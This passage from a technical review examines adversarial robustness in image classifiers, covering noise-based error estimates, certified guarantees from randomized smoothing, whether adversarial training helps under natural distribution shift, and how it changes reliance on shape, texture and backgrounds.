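| Robey and colleagues' CVaR method | 89.91 | 92.56 | 83.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 98.01 | 82.2 | 46.34 |

The first three networks do well in noise but have no accuracy under attack. The CVaR network has 33% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack but none against AutoAttack, which suggests that PGD relied on misleading gradients.

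Whether adversarial training does best in noise depends on which pictures are counted. Zhang and colleagues exclude pictures that the network already gets wrong without noise, and they criticize Robey and colleagues for including them. The adversarially trained network ranks first when these pictures are excluded and last when all pictures are counted. The ranking in Robey and colleagues' results also reverses when their figures are divided by clean accuracy, which gives about 94% for their method and 98% for PGD training.

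Excluding those pictures isolates how stable a correct label is. Including them is fairer to a user who wants correct labels in noise. The benchmark's claim that adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free" omits that the training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points here.

Accuracy in random noise did not help rank the networks that resist attack either. Seven networks trained on attacked pictures by different methods averaged between 99.27% and 99.68% in noise, counting only pictures they labeled correctly without it. The network with the highest accuracy in noise had the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack. Its training method looks for the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of errors, so it targets the regions that random noise is most likely to hit.

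The networks' accuracies differed much more under larger noise. When each value could change by up to 0.12, the average accuracy was 47% for the ordinary network, 70% for the noise-trained one and 95% for the PGD-trained one. The half-space model would predict this.

### A guarantee from accuracy in noise

All the networks above can have errors that a noise test misses. Randomized smoothing gets around this by changing the classifier. Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier g. To label a picture, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label:

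g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Suppose there are two classes, and f gives the right label to a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. Then no change with an ℓ2 length below

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the label that g gives. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, this certified radius is 0.23.

The proof considers the worst that f could do. An adversary moves the picture by δ, so the noise is now centred on x + δ. Everything that f labels correctly forms a region with a share p of the noise around x. The question is how small a share of the noise around x + δ that region could have. The answer comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests that *UniCR* (2022) also sets out in this context. The region that loses the most is a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ and which lies on the side away from x + δ. Its new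 share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The guaranteed share stays above one half, so g keeps its label, as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p). In the example, the share falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.1, to 63% after 0.2, and to 50% after 0.23.

With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B is the probability of the runner-up, as in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019).

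The error rate in noise is μ = 1 − p, so the two-class radius equals the half-space formula, −σΦ⁻¹(μ). For an ordinary network, this formula only estimates the distance to the nearest error, but a smoothed classifier cannot have an error within the radius it gives, whatever the shape of the base classifier's boundary. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee is tight, unlike earlier ones based on differential privacy and information theory. If the base classifier is linear, the nearest error of the smoothed classifier g lies exactly at the certified radius.

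The guarantee covers g but not the base classifier f. For example, f could be right everywhere except in a ball of radius 0.01 centered 0.05 from a clean picture. Gaussian noise almost never lands in the ball, so p is practically 1 and g has a large certified radius, but an attacker can still fool f with a change of about 0.04. The share of correct noisy copies can be bounded because it changes slowly as the picture moves, whereas f's label can change abruptly.

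Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples, and the guarantee holds with a probability that the user chooses. The number of samples limits the radius they can certify. If f is right on all of 100,000 noisy copies, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.1 at the same confidence would take about 24 million copies, all classified correctly.

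More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but f then has to recognise noisier pictures. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74. To cover the longest of these at σ = 0.5, the base classifier would have to be right on about 99.98% of noisy copies, and noise of that strength typically shifts a colour value by half its range. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* tries to improve smoothing by attacking the smoothed classifier directly and training on the resulting images.

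### When noise error is informative

For a smoothed classifier, accuracy in noise always gives a lower limit on the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error. For any other network, how well a noise test predicts worst-case error depends on the size of the noise and the shape of the decision boundary.

The noise must be large enough to cause errors that one can count, so it usually has to be much larger than the attack. It also helps to measure the error rate for each picture separately, because an average error rate of 2% may mean either that every picture has an error nearby or that a few hard pictures account for all the errors.

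Ford and colleagues' measurements show that ordinary and noise-trained networks tend to have boundaries flat enough for the half-space formula to work. Zhang and colleagues found that noise training raised noise scores but left accuracy under attack at zero. These results need not contradict each other, because accuracy at a fixed attack budget can stay at zero even when the errors have moved further from the inputs. Rice and colleagues' noise-trained network had a somewhat lower loss under attack than the ordinary one, which is at least consistent with a small improvement.

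The formula is less reliable for adversarially trained networks, whose nearest errors are further away than it predicts. The MNIST network that learned thresholds is an extreme case. The nearest error can also be much closer than the formula predicts. This happens when the decision boundary curves towards the image or when errors occupy a small region that noise rarely hits.

Comparing the distance the formula predicts with the distance an attack finds can therefore be more useful than either number alone. If the attack finds an error much closer, the boundary is not flat around that picture. If it finds errors only much further away, the network may have the kind of boundary that adversarial training produces, or the attack may have failed. A stronger attack, or one that doesn't use gradients, can help show which is true.

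## Whether robustness to one kind of failure brings robustness to the other

If the two failures have a common cause, networks that resist attack should also do better on photographs from a new source, and networks that do well on new sources should be harder to attack. Researchers can check both predictions on hundreds of trained networks. The main difficulty is that adversarial training makes a network worse at its original task, which usually means it does worse on other data too.

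### Comparing networks at equal ordinary accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks on seven natural shifts and on corrupted and adversarially attacked images. One natural shift is ImageNetV2, a test set that other researchers collected to reproduce the original. People label both sets about equally well. All 78 ordinarily trained networks did worse on the new set, and their accuracy on the original set predicted their accuracy on the new one almost perfectly.

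This makes raw comparisons misleading. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 75% when the pictures change, while another falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% network still gets more of the new pictures right, but it lost 14 points and the other lost only 5. Taori and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy that the trend predicts. If β is the trend line, a network's effective robustness is

ρ = accuracy on the shifted pictures − β(accuracy on the original test set)

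The trend β was fitted to the ordinarily trained networks, after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)). EfficientNet-L2, which was trained with 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. Under the trend, a network with that score would lose 8.6 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

They also report relative robustness, the change in a network's accuracy on the shifted pictures when it gets the special training. A method that lowers a network's accuracy everywhere can have positive effective robustness but negative relative robustness, in which case the user is better off without it.

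The table uses figures from their tests to show how much the choice of comparison matters. Values are in percent, except in the last column, which is in percentage points. The attack column gives the average over four PGD runs with very small budgets, at most 2/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

| Network and training | Original test set | Corrupted pictures | Mild attacks | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
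|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.13 | 41.59 | 21 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 62.42 | 32.37 | 60 | +0.53 |
| ShuffleNet, ordinary | 60.55 | 23.58 | 16 | −0.27 |
| EfficientNet-B3, AutoAugment | 81.05 | 55.50 | 32 | +0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B3, AutoAugment and AdvProp | 81.09 | 60.60 | 51 | +0.29 |

Whether adversarial training seems to help on corrupted pictures depends on which network is used for comparison. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 9 points less accurate on corrupted pictures than a ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples, but it was also 14 points less accurate on the original test set. It was 9 points more accurate on corrupted pictures than ShuffleNet, a small network with about the same accuracy on the original test set.

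*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) divides accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy, but this doesn't remove the problem. For corrupted pictures, the ratio is 0.55 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.39 for ShuffleNet, though neither had any special training. The adversarially trained network's ratio is 0.52, so it looks slightly less robust than the ResNet-50 but much more robust than ShuffleNet.

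On ImageNetV2, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ShuffleNet differ by only 0.8 points in effective robustness, although their accuracy under adversarial attack differs by 44 points.

The two EfficientNet rows are a cleaner test, because ShuffleNet differs from a ResNet-50 in more than its training. The EfficientNets have the same design, the same data augmentation and almost the same ordinary accuracy. AdvProp adds adversarial examples to the ordinary training pictures. It closed about 39% of the gap between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy under mild attacks, and about 20% of the gap for corrupted pictures. On ImageNetV2 it gained 0.12 points, which is less than 2% of the loss of more than 8.6 points that the trend predicts for a network of this accuracy.

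These results don't fit the feature account well. If adversarial training had removed features that stop working on new photographs, the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNetV2 should have held up while its ordinary accuracy fell, giving it a large positive effective robustness, but it gained only half a point. The features it lost were apparently about as useful on the new photographs as on the old ones. But ImageNetV2 imitates the original collection, so it may leave most spurious correlations intact, and a shift that breaks them would be a harder test.

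The correction also relies on a trend that is sometimes weak. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 as an exception to the linear trend. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in photographs, ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under the noise much better.

### Adversarially trained networks on unaltered pictures

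Taori and colleagues also asked whether networks with high effective robustness under synthetic changes have it under natural shifts. The table gives the correlations between the two kinds of robustness for the networks with special training or extra data. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together exactly.

| Natural shift | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
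|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| ObjectNet | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| Single video frames, first collection | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single video frames, second collection | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst of several similar frames, first collection | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst of several similar frames, second collection | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet-A, pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong | −0.12 | 0.02 |

The correlations are low partly because the networks with the highest effective robustness on ImageNetV2 mostly got it from extra data, without adversarial training. The matched pairs in the previous table are therefore better evidence. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets do worse on ObjectNet than their ordinary accuracy predicts.

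The exception is the test that uses several video frames. Each test item is a frame plus up to 20 neighbours that look almost the same to a person, and a network fails the item if it mislabels any of them. This is a worst-case test over small changes, but the changes occur naturally in the video and are not optimised. Networks trained against ℓp attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one collection and 4.9 on the other. Even so, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate on these items than the ordinary ResNet-50, by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second.

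Adversarial training also helped with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A network that combined PGD training with a design for removing noise from its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points, and its accuracy was 5.7 points higher than without the intervention. This is the strongest support for the feature account from natural shifts. A plausible explanation is that paintings lack the fine photographic texture that ordinary networks use and adversarially trained ones have learned not to use. Some networks trained on much more data had even higher effective robustness on ImageNet-R, up to 29.1 points.

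Early evidence on CIFAR-10 looked more favourable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) compared networks from its leaderboard on corrupted pictures, on CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set) and on CINIC-10 (which takes its pictures from another source). Networks with higher accuracy under attack also had higher accuracy on all of these. But Croce and colleagues note that gains under attack often came with gains in ordinary accuracy, so the gains in ordinary accuracy could explain the whole correlation.

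*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, under natural shifts and corruptions. Accuracy under attack showed no evident correlation with accuracy under shift across the CIFAR-10 networks, and only a weak correlation on ImageNet. Six of the leading CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's table have ordinary accuracy between 87% and 89%. Their accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranges from 56.7% to 66.2%, but their accuracy under shift ranges only from 69.2% to 70.6%.

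Croce and colleagues also tested shifts in which the subject is new. They gave CIFAR-10 networks pictures of textures, house numbers and objects from other classes, and checked whether the networks were less confident about these than about normal test pictures. Networks that resist ℓ∞ attacks were generally worse at this than an ordinary network, while those that resist ℓ2 attacks were about as good. This counts against the idea that a single kind of overconfidence about unfamiliar pictures causes both failures, because training against attacks should then have made networks better at detecting unfamiliar pictures too. One network in their collection did improve at both resisting attacks and detecting unfamiliar pictures, but it was explicitly trained for both.

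### Whether adversarial robustness survives a shift

A network defended with adversarial training also needs to resist attacks on images from a different source than its training data. If the training had removed whatever makes networks easy to attack, the network should resist these attacks too.

*OODRobustBench* found that much of the protection against attacks disappears under distribution shift. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks and 27 points on ImageNet. Some of this drop occurs because networks misclassify more shifted pictures even without an attack, and a network can't withstand an attack on a picture it already gets wrong. The strongest CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark scored 93.2% on the original test pictures and 70.7% under attack. On shifted pictures, those scores fell to 76.0% and 44.4%.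 Among the pictures it labeled correctly, the share that survived an attack fell from 76% to 58%, so the shift also weakened the protection itself.

Protection against attacks can be narrow. With one method, HAT, accuracy under attack fell by 46 points when the pictures also had Gaussian noise, compared with 9 points for the average network.

Accuracy under attack on the original pictures predicts accuracy under attack on shifted ones, and the relationship is nearly linear for most shifts. Li, Wang and colleagues extended these lines to a hypothetical network that no attack could fool on the original pictures. They predict that under ℓ∞ attacks it would keep only 66% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and 43% on shifted ImageNet pictures. For ImageNet pictures with fog, accuracy under attack would rise by about 1 point for every 10 points gained on the original pictures. These extrapolations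 go far beyond any existing network, so I would treat them as describing the current trend, not a limit.

The loss of robustness on a new source may depend on training with a single source. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained robust networks on several sources and tested them on an unseen one. Both measured and certified robustness carried over to the new source. How well they carried over had little to do with how similar the new pictures looked to the training pictures. In a medical application, training with adversarial examples made robustness carry over much better, with minimal effect on ordinary accuracy. These findings are compatible with the loss, because robustness can carry over to a new source and still be lower there.

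Protection against one attack doesn't reliably extend to others either. *OODRobustBench* tested networks on the original test pictures with attacks not used in training. Robustness to the trained ℓp attack predicted robustness to other ℓp attacks well, but on CIFAR-10 it did not predict robustness to two others, one that moves pixels slightly and one that limits changes by a measure of perceived similarity. If adversarial training doesn't even protect against a different kind of small change, its failure to help on new photographs is less surprising.

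### Networks that handle shift well and fail under attack

The reverse test is whether networks that do well on new pictures, without any defence against attack, also resist attack. In Taori and colleagues' tests, training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts. The table compares networks of the same design trained with and without extra data, on the same measures as before.

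| Network | Training data | Original test set | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Mild attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13 | −0.77 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-50 | With extra web photographs | 81.18 | +1.35 | 21.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 79.31 | −0.34 | 25.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | With Instagram photographs | 82.69 | +1.59 | 30.1 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.31 | +0.27 | 22.5 |
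| ResNet-152 | ImageNet with 11,000 classes | 76.18 | +2.09 | 30.6 |

Extra data improved the ResNet-50's accuracy on both test sets but didn't change its accuracy under attack. The other two networks gained 5 and 8 points under attack, far less than the 39 points the ResNet-50 gained from adversarial training. This is a fairly weak test, because the extra data improved effective robustness by only about two points.

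Two methods in *OODRobustBench*, CARD-Deck and PLAT, improved accuracy on shifted images much more. Both were among the leading entries in RobustBench's ranking for corrupted images. The figures below compare their CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, with that of a standard adversarially trained network.

| Method | Original test set | Shifted pictures | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
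| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 |

Most of the advantage that PLAT and CARD-Deck have on shifted pictures comes from their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures. After correcting for that, they still have an effective robustness of 4.0 and 5.4 points, compared with −1.1 for the adversarially trained network. Yet an attacker can fool both on almost every picture.

CLIP is the best-known network of this kind, because it was trained on very varied pictures with captions. Salvatore and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it is still vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also found that the set of CIFAR-sized pictures that CLIP matches strongly to "a photo of a cat" had a participation ratio of about 2,650, more than 200 times that of real cat photographs.

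How robust CLIP appears to distribution shift depends on the baseline. The usual calculation of effective robustness treats ImageNet accuracy as ordinary accuracy, but CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits separate trend lines to networks trained on ImageNet and networks trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million web images. If a whole family of networks lies on a different line, one network's distance from the ImageNet line reflects its training data more than any special robustness.

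*Accuracy on the Line* offers a theoretical reason why attacks don't follow the pattern of natural shifts. In its simplified model, a shift moves the data in some direction. If the direction doesn't depend on the networks being tested, their accuracy before and after the shift can follow a common trend. If an adversary who knows the networks picks the direction, the relationship can become highly non-linear, and networks with similar ordinary accuracy can differ widely under attack. Better training data can therefore raise a network's accuracy on both ordinary and naturally shifted data without changing its most vulnerable direction.

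### Partial repairs and mismatched perturbations

Supporters of a shared cause have two replies to all this, and both are reasonable up to a point.

One possible explanation is that the repairs are incomplete. Even the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in these studies misclassify more than a quarter of attacked images, so most of the cause may remain.

But a partial repair should still bring a partial benefit. The EfficientNet with AdvProp closed more than a third of its gap under mild attacks but almost none of its gap on ImageNetV2. The six CIFAR-10 networks ranged over nearly ten points of accuracy under attack, with no matching difference under shift. The reply holds only if the benefit appears late, once a network is close to human robustness. That is possible, but there is no sign of it in the data so far.

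The same reply works better for CLIP. Its varied training data may have helped mainly by including the kinds of pictures that are a distribution shift for a network trained on ImageNet. If so, CLIP's training avoided the failure without removing its cause, and we shouldn't expect CLIP to resist adversarial attacks.

The other reply, also from defenders of the worst-case approach, is that adversarial training used the wrong perturbations. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that adversarial perturbations beyond the ℓp norms can help with robustness in a more general sense.

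*OODRobustBench* has some evidence for this. Networks trained against attacks that change colours had an effective robustness of 2.8 points on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures, and one version of training against attacks limited by perceived similarity gave 2.3, compared with −1.1 for standard ℓ∞ training. The first two networks were ResNet-50s and the ℓ∞ one was a ResNet-18, so architecture may explain part of the difference. Training against attacks that move pixels slightly gave −1.6, so changing the perturbation doesn't always help. Both gains are smaller than those of PLAT and CARD-Deck.

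Combining the two kinds of repair hasn't worked well yet. One method in the benchmark trains against several attacks and treats each as a separate environment, so that the network should learn what holds across all of them. It did worse than plain PGD training on distribution-shifted images, whether or not the images were attacked. Li, Wang and colleagues still think the combination is promising and suggest using groups of data as the environments.

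The second reply can be used to excuse any negative result. Whenever adversarial training fails to help with some shift, a supporter can say that another set of perturbations would have helped. To make the claim testable, they would have to name the perturbations before seeing the results.

Researchers could test for a shared cause by choosing a shift, such as pictures from another hospital, and a set of perturbations that should cover it, such as changes of contrast, colour and fine texture. They would train a network until strong attacks within that set hardly lower its accuracy, then compare it with ordinary networks that are equally accurate on unshifted, unattacked pictures. If its effective robustness at the other hospital is still close to zero, whatever made the network easy to attack did not cause its failure there, which would refute the shared cause. If the accuracy gap at the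 other hospital shrinks in step with the gap under attack, the result supports a shared cause.

The design of *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) would suit this experiment. The paper compares an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained only on non-robust features, using medical images with and without artificial corruptions. Researchers could replace the corrupted images with images from other hospitals.

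A network that lost no accuracy on shifts its training data did not cover, but that an attacker could still fool with a tiny change, would show decisively that robustness to distribution shift does not bring adversarial robustness. Kindermans and Staats' curve network comes close, but the shift it was tested on was mild. CLIP would be a better candidate if researchers could find kinds of pictures that its training data certainly lacked.

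## Whether adversarially trained image models rely less on spurious features

Accuracy on photographs from a new source is an indirect test of what a network relies on, because many things change at once. Researchers can test this directly by altering one feature of a picture, such as its texture or background, and checking whether the network's label changes.

The feature account holds that attackers exploit the same features that fail in new environments. If so, adversarially trained networks should do well on tests of reliance on spurious features. The first tests, which compared reliance on shape and texture, seemed to support this, but later tests of reliance on backgrounds mostly did not.

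### Shape and texture

People recognise objects mainly by shape, while ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur. A network that depends on texture will struggle with silhouettes because they have no texture.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, repainted test pictures in other styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the outlines. On Tiny ImageNet, an ordinary network still correctly labeled 7% of the pictures it had gotten right before the repainting, while adversarially trained networks scored between 15% and 21%. On Caltech-256, the ordinary network scored 17% and the adversarially trained networks 20–23%. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so Zhang and Zhu also trained an ordinary network to a similarly low accuracy. It scored only 7% on Tiny ImageNet and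 10% on Caltech-256, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the gain.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, used a more direct test called cue conflict. Each picture combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the network's label shows which of the two it relied on. The table gives the results, in percent, for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training and one with adversarial training (ℓ2 budget 3). The first row counts only pictures that the network labeled by shape or by texture. The other rows count only pictures that both networks had labeled correctly before the pictures were altered.

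| Test | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Followed shape when shape and texture disagreed | 22.2 | 70.4 |
| Pictures reduced to pure black and white | 17.0 | 53.9 |
| Silhouettes | 4.0 | 22.3 |
| Pictures cut into patches and scrambled | 58.0 | 34.5 |
| Common corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 56.9 | 48.8 |

The adversarially trained network used shape much more. It did worse on images scrambled to destroy shape and on common corruptions. Of the other two architectures tested, GoogLeNet also did worse on corruptions, but AlexNet improved from 35% to 45%.

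The shift towards shape occurs under more than one norm, and in vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested XCiT networks, a type of vision transformer, on the cue-conflict pictures. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 raised the share of pictures that the smallest XCiT labeled by shape from 26% to 47%. For a ResNet-50 the share rose from 17% to 43%, while people labeled 78% by shape. However, the same XCiT's average accuracy over 17 kinds of altered picture fell from 69% to 61%, and its accuracy on pictures with changed contrast fell from 99% to 48%.

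These results are weaker evidence about spurious features than they look, because cue conflict measures a preference between two cues, which can change without the network getting better at using either. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) measures sensitivity to shape and to texture separately. One alternative training recipe raised a ResNet-50's sensitivity to shape from 0.56 to 0.83, but its preference for shape in the cue-conflict test fell from 0.18 to 0.16. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s trained in different ways and found that shape bias and the other biases it measured were not enough to predict how well a network generalises.

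The other problem is that texture is not necessarily a spurious feature. Elephant skin appears on elephants in any photograph, so for photographs it is arguably a core feature. Backgrounds also contain shapes, which a network could rely on. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested a ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures, one of the most shape-biased networks by the cue-conflict measure. When they showed it abstract shapes hidden in natural scenes, its internal representations still grouped the pictures mainly by scene. A network can therefore prefer shape to texture and still depend on the background.

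### Why an attack can make a spurious feature worth using

Moayeri and colleagues use a simple linear model to show why adversarial training could increase reliance on a spurious feature. The model predicts a number Y as a weighted sum of features X. Y depends only on the core features, through true weights θ*, plus random noise. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones, but their true weights are zero.

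Let θ be the model's own weights. An adversary who may change X by up to ε in some norm can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where q marks the dual norm. For an ℓ2 attack, this is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For an ℓ∞ attack, it is the sum of their absolute sizes. The adversary can always pick the direction that adds to the model's existing error, so the worst squared error is

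( |Y − prediction| + ε‖θ‖_q )²

Without an attack, the error follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance

σ_θ² = (θ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ*) + σ_w²

where Σ contains the variances and covariances of the features and σ_w is the standard deviation of the noise in Y. The average absolute size of such an error is c₁σ_θ, with c₁ = √(2/π), or about 0.80. Expanding the square and averaging gives

adversarial loss = c₂σ_θ² + (c₁σ_θ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

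with c₂ = 1 − c₁², about 0.36. The true weights make σ_θ as small as possible, but they don't usually make the whole expression as small as possible, because other weights may have a smaller norm.

Suppose one core feature and one spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true weights on (core, spurious) are (1, 0), the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and the adversary's budget is 0.5. The table compares the true weights with weights that use both features.

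| Weights | Squared error, no attack | Loss, ℓ2 attack | Loss, ℓ∞ attack | Squared error, no attack, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.010 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.01 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.042 | 0.290 | 0.456 | 0.33 |

Using the spurious feature helps the model under the ℓ2 attack. If the model uses only the core feature, the adversary uses its whole budget to change that feature and moves the prediction by 0.5. If the model uses both, the adversary has to split the budget. The best split changes the core feature by 0.42 and the spurious one by 0.28, which moves the prediction by only 0.36. This protection outweighs the model's slightly worse predictions on unperturbed inputs.

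Relying on the spurious feature stops helping when the environment changes. If the correlation disappears, the model that uses both features has 33 times the squared error of the other model, even without an attack. In this example, the best model under any ℓ2 attack budget relies somewhat on the spurious feature, unless the budget is so large that the best model ignores both features.

An ℓ∞ adversary can change both features by the full 0.5 at once, so it can move the prediction by 0.5 with either set of weights. Using the spurious feature therefore offers no protection and only adds error.

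That holds only because the two features vary equally. If the spurious feature varied three times as widely, a weight of 0.13 would have the same effect as a weight of 0.4 did before, and the same attack on that feature would do a third of the damage. The ℓ∞ loss of the model that uses both features would fall to 0.296, below the 0.340 of the model that uses only the core feature. With a correlation of 0.9, using the spurious feature lowers the ℓ∞ loss once that feature varies about 1.1 times as widely as the core feature.

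Moayeri and colleagues ran the same comparison with two core and three spurious features. For ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of the squared weights on spurious features rose with the attack budget. For large ℓ1 budgets, this share levels off at the fraction of features that are spurious, which would be 60% here. When they broke the spurious correlations, an adversarially trained model that used every feature always degraded more than one limited to the core features.

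They acknowledge two limits of the theory. It assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which suits a background better than a colour, and that training data is unlimited. A third limit matters more for this question. In their set-up, the spurious features add no information beyond the core features, so ordinary training gives them no weight. Adversarial training can then only leave the model's reliance on them at zero or increase it. Real networks already use backgrounds after ordinary training, and the theory doesn't show whether adversarial training would reduce that reliance.

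### Tests on twenty networks

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Ten were ResNet-18s and ten were ResNet-50s, with one of each trained at each of five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. They compared each network with a normally trained one of the same architecture.

Moayeri and colleagues first tested the networks on two kinds of shifted images. ImageNet-C degrades both the object and the background, which preserves spurious correlations, while ObjectNet's household photographs break many of them. The networks all kept roughly the same fraction of their ordinary accuracy on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet the adversarially trained ones kept a smaller fraction than the others. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts accuracy under shift specifically when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

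This is the weakest of their tests. The fraction can be lower simply because a network is less accurate, as ShuffleNet's was on ImageNet-C. The unusual poses in ObjectNet could also explain part of the drop.

The next tests used RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet pictures in ten broad classes with the object's pixels marked. The researchers added noise to either the object or the background and compared the drops in accuracy, adjusting for how well each network tolerates noise in general. A network that relies on the object should lose more accuracy when the noise covers the object. The researchers repeated the test on Salient ImageNet-1M, which marks the core regions of pictures from all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

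ImageNet-9 instead pastes objects from nine broad classes onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class. The difference in accuracy between the two versions, called the background gap, measures how much a network depends on a background that matches the object. For the last test, on Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They then compared accuracy on birds with their usual background and birds with the wrong one.

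| Test | ℓ2 training | ℓ∞ training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the object (RIVAL10) | Lower | Lower |
| Sensitivity to core regions (Salient ImageNet-1M) | Lower | Not lower |
| Larger background gap than the ordinary network (ImageNet-9) | 9 of 10 networks | 5 of 10 |
| Larger gap between usual and wrong backgrounds (Waterbirds) | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The ℓ2 results are consistent, and the gaps grew almost steadily with the training budget. The ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when the backgrounds came from random classes, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The ℓ∞ results on the two background tests are about what you would expect if the training had no effect on average.

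Lower ordinary accuracy could also explain some of this. *Corner Cases* (2025) describes earlier work that concluded more accurate networks rely less on backgrounds, and the ResNet-50 trained with the largest ℓ2 budget has 56% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. Zhang and Zhu's underfitted network would have been a useful control.

But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ networks were almost equally accurate. A ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 scored 62.8% on ordinary pictures, and one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 scored 63.9%. If lower accuracy alone made networks depend on backgrounds, both kinds of training should have had about the same effect. The difference between their effects is the best evidence for the theory, because the split budget predicts it.

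The theory may also explain why ℓ∞ training had different effects on RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M. RIVAL10 has ten broad classes whose backgrounds look very different, so an adversary needs a large change to make one class's background resemble another's. Salient ImageNet-1M has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so a small change may be enough. The spurious features would then have a smaller scale on the 1,000-class task, and ℓ∞ training should favor them less. Moayeri and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not measure the scale of the spurious features in either dataset.

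### A cue that makes a network harder to attack

The split-budget argument implies that a spurious feature can protect a network as long as its link to the label holds. Moayeri and colleagues tested this with tinted CIFAR-10 pictures and found that the more reliably the tint predicted the label, the more accurate networks were under attack. The tint changed one colour channel by 0.25, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an adversary with that budget could not have turned a red tint into a green one. The tint was therefore a robust feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definitions.

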